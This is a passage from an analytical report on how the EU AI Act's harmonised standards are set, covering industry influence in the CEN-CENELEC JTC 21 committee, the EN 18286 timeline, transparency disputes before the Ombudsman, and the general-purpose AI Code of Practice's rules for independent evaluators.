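| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, so the researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others named as members. They could not confirm every claim. The Commission said at the time that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the share from corporations and consultancies could have been as low as 39%, if none of the people the researchers missed worked for one, or as high as 68%, if all of them did. People who advertise their work on LinkedIn may also differ from those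 who don't.

The committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list. In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry was still the majority, but said that highly technical standards need industry's input and that civil society was better represented than in other safety standards. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that, according to a March 2025 survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

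Both counts could be roughly right. The membership may have changed, some experts may not have answered the survey, and a self-employed consultant might count as independent in one count and as industry in the other. Outsiders can't settle the question because the survey's results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform.

### Seven countries, one line manager

Membership counts also reveal little about who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries, who all turned out to have the same line manager, voiced very similar opinions that looked like consensus.

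Large companies are also well placed in the mirror committees. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands and more than half in France. In the UK, which still takes part in CEN and CENELEC, two of the 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but could still influence a meeting by choosing which points to press.

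Consultants make these ties harder to trace because they do not have to reveal their clients. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the meeting rules also require them to get consent before revealing who else took part or whom those people work for.

A dispute over quality management provides the best evidence of what companies wanted. American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI that Hadfield and Clark criticised for leaving the hard choices to business. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. But the standard deals with risks to an organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. One expert warned that under the standard's definition of risk, companies could have balanced human rights against profit.

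JTC 21 eventually agreed to review the international standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The European Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the AI Act's requirements. So industry did not get its way, but the argument delayed work on the European standard by more than a year.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard and can write its own specifications instead, which is an important safeguard. Its officials can't write the standards' technical content, but seven of them follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. For earlier standards, the Commission had hired reviewers from the consultancy EY, which works for technology companies and has staff on JTC 21, but it decided to review the AI standards itself. The reviewers' checklist is less independent, because the Commission agreed its criteria with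 CEN and CENELEC.

In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo defend private standards as a realistic second-best. They argue that critics should compare standard-setters with real governments, which are often slow and short of expertise, rather than with an ideal regulator. They accept that industry can capture a standard-setter but think better rules on participation can manage the risk. Their case depends partly on standards being voluntary, which lets companies try rival standards and keep the best. This argument applies less well in the EU, where only a standard cited in the Official Journal brings the presumption of conformity.

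### Seats without votes

An EU regulation from 2012 gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to be represented in standard-setting. Each has its own representative organisation, which receives EU money but cannot vote on a standard.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding a year, for all its standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
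| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly observes |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a task group on inclusiveness |

These groups have no vote, but they can influence the drafts because the working groups decide by consensus. Small Business Standards leads the group that drafts several of the most important standards, but it represents businesses, which may want simple requirements as much as strict ones. ETUC, the trade union federation, must spread its €366,000 over every product and workplace standard that matters to workers.

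A levy like the one that funds US accounting standards could pay for more grants to these groups. The grants would help, but they would not give the groups a vote. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that the system is ill-equipped to deal with the risks of AI to consumers.

### From draft to Official Journal

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. To meet it, a provider must set up procedures for governing, documenting and maintaining its AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act.

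| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards |
| October 2025 | JTC 21 submits the draft, prEN 18286 |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The national bodies' approval vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's decision citing the standard takes effect |

The enquiry dates come from Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software. The date of the vote comes from CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert. The enquiry took 84 of the 1,241 days between the request and the citation, about 7%, so public comment was not the main cause of delay. The same was true of NIST's guidance.

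CEN and CENELEC hold the enquiry on a draft "via the members". Anyone can in principle comment, but a critic writes to a national body, whose committee decides what position the country will take. A comment that the committee rejects may never reach JTC 21 as part of that country's position.

Greece's standards body displayed the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), on its website. Germany's standards body, DIN, sold it for €149.80 or more, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). DIN published its version on 20 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. If Lumenova's dates are right, the European enquiry had closed a month before DIN's began. German comments could still have influenced the country's vote in June, but changing a text is much harder at that stage.

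After the enquiry, the responsible working group reviews the comments and decides what to change. Its members include experts from companies that will have to follow the standard. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents, which seem to include both the comments and the replies, should not leave the bodies involved. Outsiders can compare the draft with the final standard, but they can't see who asked for a change or why the group rejected other requests. S&P has to publish more than this when it changes how it rates companies.

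This secrecy will matter more for the standard on risk management because risk management, unlike quality management, involves deciding how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. The draft of that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May.

### The decision to speed up

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. By that autumn six drafts were badly delayed, and the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In October, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards responded with measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the final vote if the national bodies had approved it at the enquiry stage, as ETUC's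 *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains.

Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reported opposition from several key people involved.

Their concern was reasonable. A country may approve a draft on the understanding that the working group will fix certain faults. Without a final vote, it cannot formally reject the revised text if the group fixes none of them or adds new ones. A group chosen from the most active experts is also likely to favour employers who can afford to let staff spend months on standards. However, the public enquiry remained in place, and late standards leave companies without clear instructions. EN 18286 went through a further approval vote, so it does not appear to have used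 the shortcut.

People disagree about why the work was late. A presentation to the Council of the European Union attributed the delay to the novelty and complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Some of the people whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large technology companies were stalling because they preferred international standards, but they offered no proof that the delay was deliberate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave the late standards as one reason for the changes. Companies that take part in standard-setting could therefore gain from slowing it down, even if they don't get the text they want.

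### The right to read the law

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission had refused to give two nonprofits copies of several standards. People often call the ruling the Malamud judgment, after Carl Malamud, the founder of one of the nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org.

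The judgment threatens the income that national bodies earn from selling standards. The European Commission reads it as covering a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. On that reading, people gained a right to see EN 18286 in October 2026, nine months after the public enquiry had ended. The Commission argues that it must refuse requests for drafts and minutes because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

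In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court did not decide whether the public may see minutes or lists of participants. She was investigating a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and apply conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups.

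The Commission replied that its expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, and that applying the same rule to JTC 21 would remove AI providers and their knowledge. This is a good argument against excluding them but not against disclosure, since an engineer from Google could contribute just as much if the public knew where the engineer worked. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

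Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the standard-setters and reviews their work properly. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the standard-setters to be more open and made several suggestions. The Commission could act on these in new legislation. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) reports that it has proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012.

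### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU used a different process for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office chose experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, to chair the working groups drafting a Code of Practice. The chairs had to be independent of the developers and declare their interests. They published successive drafts from November 2024 and the final Code in July 2025.

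| | EN 18286 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Experts from industry and elsewhere | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Conflicts of interest | Companies' staff may write the text, and the public can't see who they are | Chairs had to declare their interests |
| Reading the drafts | Free or paid, depending on the country | Free online |
| Commenting | Through a national body | Open consultation at the start, then comments from participants who had signed up |
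| Developers' access | Seats in the working groups and mirror committees | Separate workshops with the chairs |
| Final check | Commission | Commission and member states |

The opening consultation drew 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. But the developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, argues that this access gave the developers too much influence. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the report's conclusion that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

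The chairs had good reasons to meet developers, who know how their models work and which tests are practical. But they could have opened these private meetings to scrutiny by publishing the minutes or letting a few outside researchers attend. The developers still had to persuade authors who did not work for them, whereas in JTC 21 their own employees can draft the standards.

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. A developer that signs it agrees to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test such a model, as well as testing it internally. There are two exceptions:

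- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process.
- The developer searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test questions or the model's answers without permission. This restriction would make it harder to train a later model to pass the same test.

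Developers also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to models after release, and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish what they find. In the formula for evaluators that depend on access, these commitments lower *q*, the chance that an honest report will end the relationship with the developer. Evaluators that refuse fees, such as METR, would benefit most.

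These rules go further than the White House Accord, which doesn't mention access or retaliation, but they let the developer choose the evaluator. The Code sets up neither a levy nor a third party to assign evaluators. A developer could also abuse the second exception by offering a fee so low or a timetable so impractical that no qualified evaluator applies. Publishing the terms of each search would let outsiders judge whether the developer had really tried to find one.

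Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign can try to show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act in some other way, with or without an outside evaluator.
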